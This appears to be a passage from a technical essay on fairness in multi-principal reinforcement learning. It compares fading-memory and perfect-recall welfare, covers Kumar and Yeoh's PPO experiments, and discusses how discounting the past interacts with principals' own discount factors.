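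- At g = 0.9, Alice's memory is 6.51 when Bob arrives. Bob gets the next five goods, and from then on they alternate. Alice stays about five goods ahead.
- At g = 1, Bob gets the next ten goods before Alice gets another.

Kumar and Yeoh argue that the last result may be unfair to Alice, who took nothing from Bob while he was absent. But a fading memory records absence and neglect in the same way. If Bob had been there from the start and the agent had ignored him for ten steps, the memories would be the same, and the agent would disregard half of a genuine grievance. A designer who thinks newcomers have no claim for the time before they arrived can start the count when Bob arrives instead of using a fading memory.

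### A bound on the memory

The stronger case for fading memory is computational. If every reward lies between 0 and u_max, and g is below 1, the memory can never exceed u_max/(1 − g):

1. Substitute the formula for Z into itself repeatedly. This gives Z(t) = u(t) + g u(t − 1) + g² u(t − 2) + … + gᵗ u(0).
2. Replace every reward with u_max, which can only raise the sum. So Z(t) ≤ u_max (1 + g + g² + … + gᵗ).
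3. The series in brackets stays below 1/(1 − g), however large t is.

Under perfect recall, the total can reach (t + 1) u_max, so it has no fixed limit. Suppose rewards are at most 1 and the agent rounds each memory to a grid with spacing 0.1. With g = 0.99, about 1,000 grid cells per principal are enough for a run of any length, whereas perfect recall needs 100,000 after 10,000 steps.

Under the theorem, the memory needed doesn't keep growing with time, but it still grows exponentially with the number of principals. With ten principals, these grids have 10³⁰ and 10⁵⁰ combinations, and no agent can visit even the smaller number. In runs shorter than 1/(1 − g) steps, the bound also isn't lower than the largest possible total.

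Averaging the rewards keeps the memory between 0 and u_max even at g = 1, but the agent then needs the step count t to update the average, and t grows without limit. The newest reward also gets a weight of only 1/t, whereas its weight in a fading average settles at 1 − g.

To choose g, a designer can start from the half-life, the number of steps after which a past reward counts half as much. The half-life is about 7 steps for g = 0.9 and 69 for g = 0.99.

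### Learning over longer and longer runs

Kumar and Yeoh tested this idea with ten principals and two indivisible goods per step. A principal who receives a good gets a reward equal to its current need, a random number between 0 and 1. Two advantaged principals always have needs between 0.8 and 1, so an agent that maximizes only total utility would tend to favor them. The agent observes the current needs and the memories, then chooses one of the 45 possible pairs of recipients. The agent's reward is 0.1 times the total utility at that step plus 0.9 times the increase in the welfare of the memories.

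The simulations used PPO agents trained for a million steps with g at 0, 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and 1. Episodes lasted from 100 to 10,000 steps, with ten training runs per setting. Inequality was measured by the Gini coefficient of the principals' full, undiscounted totals, which is 0 when all totals are equal. Using full totals for every agent is a strength of the design, because an agent with a fading memory is still scored on the rewards it has discounted.

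Agents with perfect recall learned fair policies for episodes of up to 500 steps. They did worse in longer episodes, and at 10,000 steps they were no fairer than agents with g = 0. Agents with a suitable fading memory stayed fair at every episode length. Nash welfare required only g = 0.9, while max-min welfare required 0.99. At g = 0.999, results were similar to those with perfect recall up to about 1,000 steps and better beyond that.

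These results support fading memory as a practical training method. They are weaker evidence for the paper's claim that growth of the state space causes the failure of perfect recall. The network receives 20 numbers in every case and doesn't store a grid. Two other things change along with the episode length:

- A million steps contain 10,000 episodes of 100 steps but only 100 episodes of 10,000 steps. Very large totals occur only late in those few episodes, so the agent gets little practice with them.
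- Under Nash welfare, the paper uses the sum of logarithms, so the reward for fairness shrinks as the totals grow. If everybody's total is about 1,700 near the end of a long episode, a good worth 0.9 raises the logarithm by 0.0005. With g = 0.99, the memories level off near 17, and the same good raises it by about 0.05.

The second effect can't explain the failure under max-min welfare, where raising the lowest total by a given amount earns the same reward at any time. The training curves suggest that some of the weaker agents were still catching up when training stopped, and Kumar and Yeoh interpret this as slower learning. Under max-min welfare only the gaps between totals matter, so a useful comparison would have been an agent that stores each total minus the lowest one, as one of the doughnut baselines does. These numbers stay small as long as the allocation is fair.

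The poor results at g = 0 also have a simpler explanation than lack of memory. Eight of the ten principals get nothing at any given step, so step-by-step max-min welfare is always zero and the agent receives no reward for fairness. A policy without memory could still do well. If it served the two advantaged principals with probability 0.188 and otherwise served the two others with the greatest needs, each principal would average about 0.169 per step. The total would be 1.69, only 6% below the 1.8 from always serving the advantaged pair.

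The training method also depends on a second discount factor. Without discounting of future rewards, the increases in welfare would add up to the welfare of the final memories, which at g = 0.9 depend almost entirely on the last few dozen steps. The agent could be unfair for most of the run. If it discounts future rewards by γ, and welfare starts at zero, the sum over an endless run becomes

(1 − γ) × [W(Z(0)) + γ W(Z(1)) + γ² W(Z(2)) + …]

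so the fairness of every step counts. Kumar and Yeoh use the default settings of their software library, where γ is 0.99.

### Discounting the past and discounting the future

The memory factor g sets how long an old inequality counts. A principal's discount factor γᵢ sets how much less a delayed reward is worth to that principal. Suppose A receives a reward of 1 at step 0, B receives a reward of 1 at step 1, and g and both discount factors are 0.5.

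- Discounting the future, A's return is 1 and B's is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.
- Discounting the past, A's memory after step 1 is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and B's is 1.

By their returns, B is worse off because B had to wait. By their memories, A is worse off because A's reward is older. An agent that uses the memories will serve A next. (Pitis's historical discounting is different again, since it fades out old commitments about the future and not old rewards.)

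An agent that cares about whole discounted returns needs a memory in which the past grows. Dividing a principal's discounted running total by γᵗ expresses it in the value of step t, and this turns the update into

Z(t) = Z(t − 1)/γ + u(t)

The memory factor is therefore 1/γ, or 1.11 for a discount factor of 0.9. Perfect recall, a memory factor of 1, is correct only for a principal who doesn't discount. A factor below 1 moves the running total even further from whole returns.

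The difference affects how much an agent should give a principal to make up for a loss. Suppose a principal misses out on one unit at step 0 because the agent gives it to somebody else, and the agent makes up for it at step 3.

| Standard | Units owed at step 3 |
|---|---|
| Return of a principal with discount factor 0.5 | 8 |
| Return of a principal with discount factor 0.9 | 1.37 |
| Perfect recall | 1 |
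| Fading memory, g = 0.9 | 0.73 |

The first two rows give the amounts that restore the principal's own return, and the last two give how much of the other principal's lead remains in memory. Perfect recall undercompensates both principals for the wait, and fading memory makes the shortfall larger, with the impatient principal losing more than the other in both cases.

### One memory factor for principals of unequal patience

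Neither Alamdari and colleagues nor Kumar and Yeoh give the principals different discount factors, so we can only infer whether a shared memory factor is fair to principals of unequal patience. The sharing model gives a tentative answer.

With discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9 and a divisible good, an agent that maximises Nash or max-min welfare of the memories splits the good equally at every step, whatever the shared g. Each principal gets a normalised return of 0.5, as under step-by-step welfare, and misses the gains from the three-step plan. If the good is indivisible and g is between 0 and 1, an agent that looks one step ahead alternates between the principals. Because the memories start out equal, the agent has no reason to serve the impatient principal first, although this would double that principal's return compared with going second.

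Giving each principal a memory factor equal to its own discount factor makes things worse, because the agent quickly forgets the impatient principal's rewards and keeps treating that principal as deprived. If the agent equalises the two memories, the impatient principal's share rises from 50% towards 83%, and the normalised returns are 0.577 for the impatient principal and 0.257 for the patient one. Multiplying each memory by 1 − g corrects the long-run share but still doesn't produce the early-late trade.

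For Nash welfare, the factors that match the principals' returns are 1/0.5 = 2 and 1/0.9 = 1.11. An agent that plans ahead with these memories can carry out the three-step plan, because the impatient principal's early rewards count more and more against further claims. The memories grow exponentially, but the agent can avoid this by storing rewards discounted to step 0 along with each principal's discount clock. Those numbers are also bounded, so the agent can keep its memory bounded without discounting the past, though it needs increasing precision to distinguish late rewards.

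A shared factor still has the advantage of giving principals with the same history of rewards the same claim, which suits a public rule about how long a grievance should count. It also gives nobody a reason to misreport their patience. If an agent owed eight units to an impatient principal and 1.37 to a patient one, both would have a strong reason to claim impatience after a loss.
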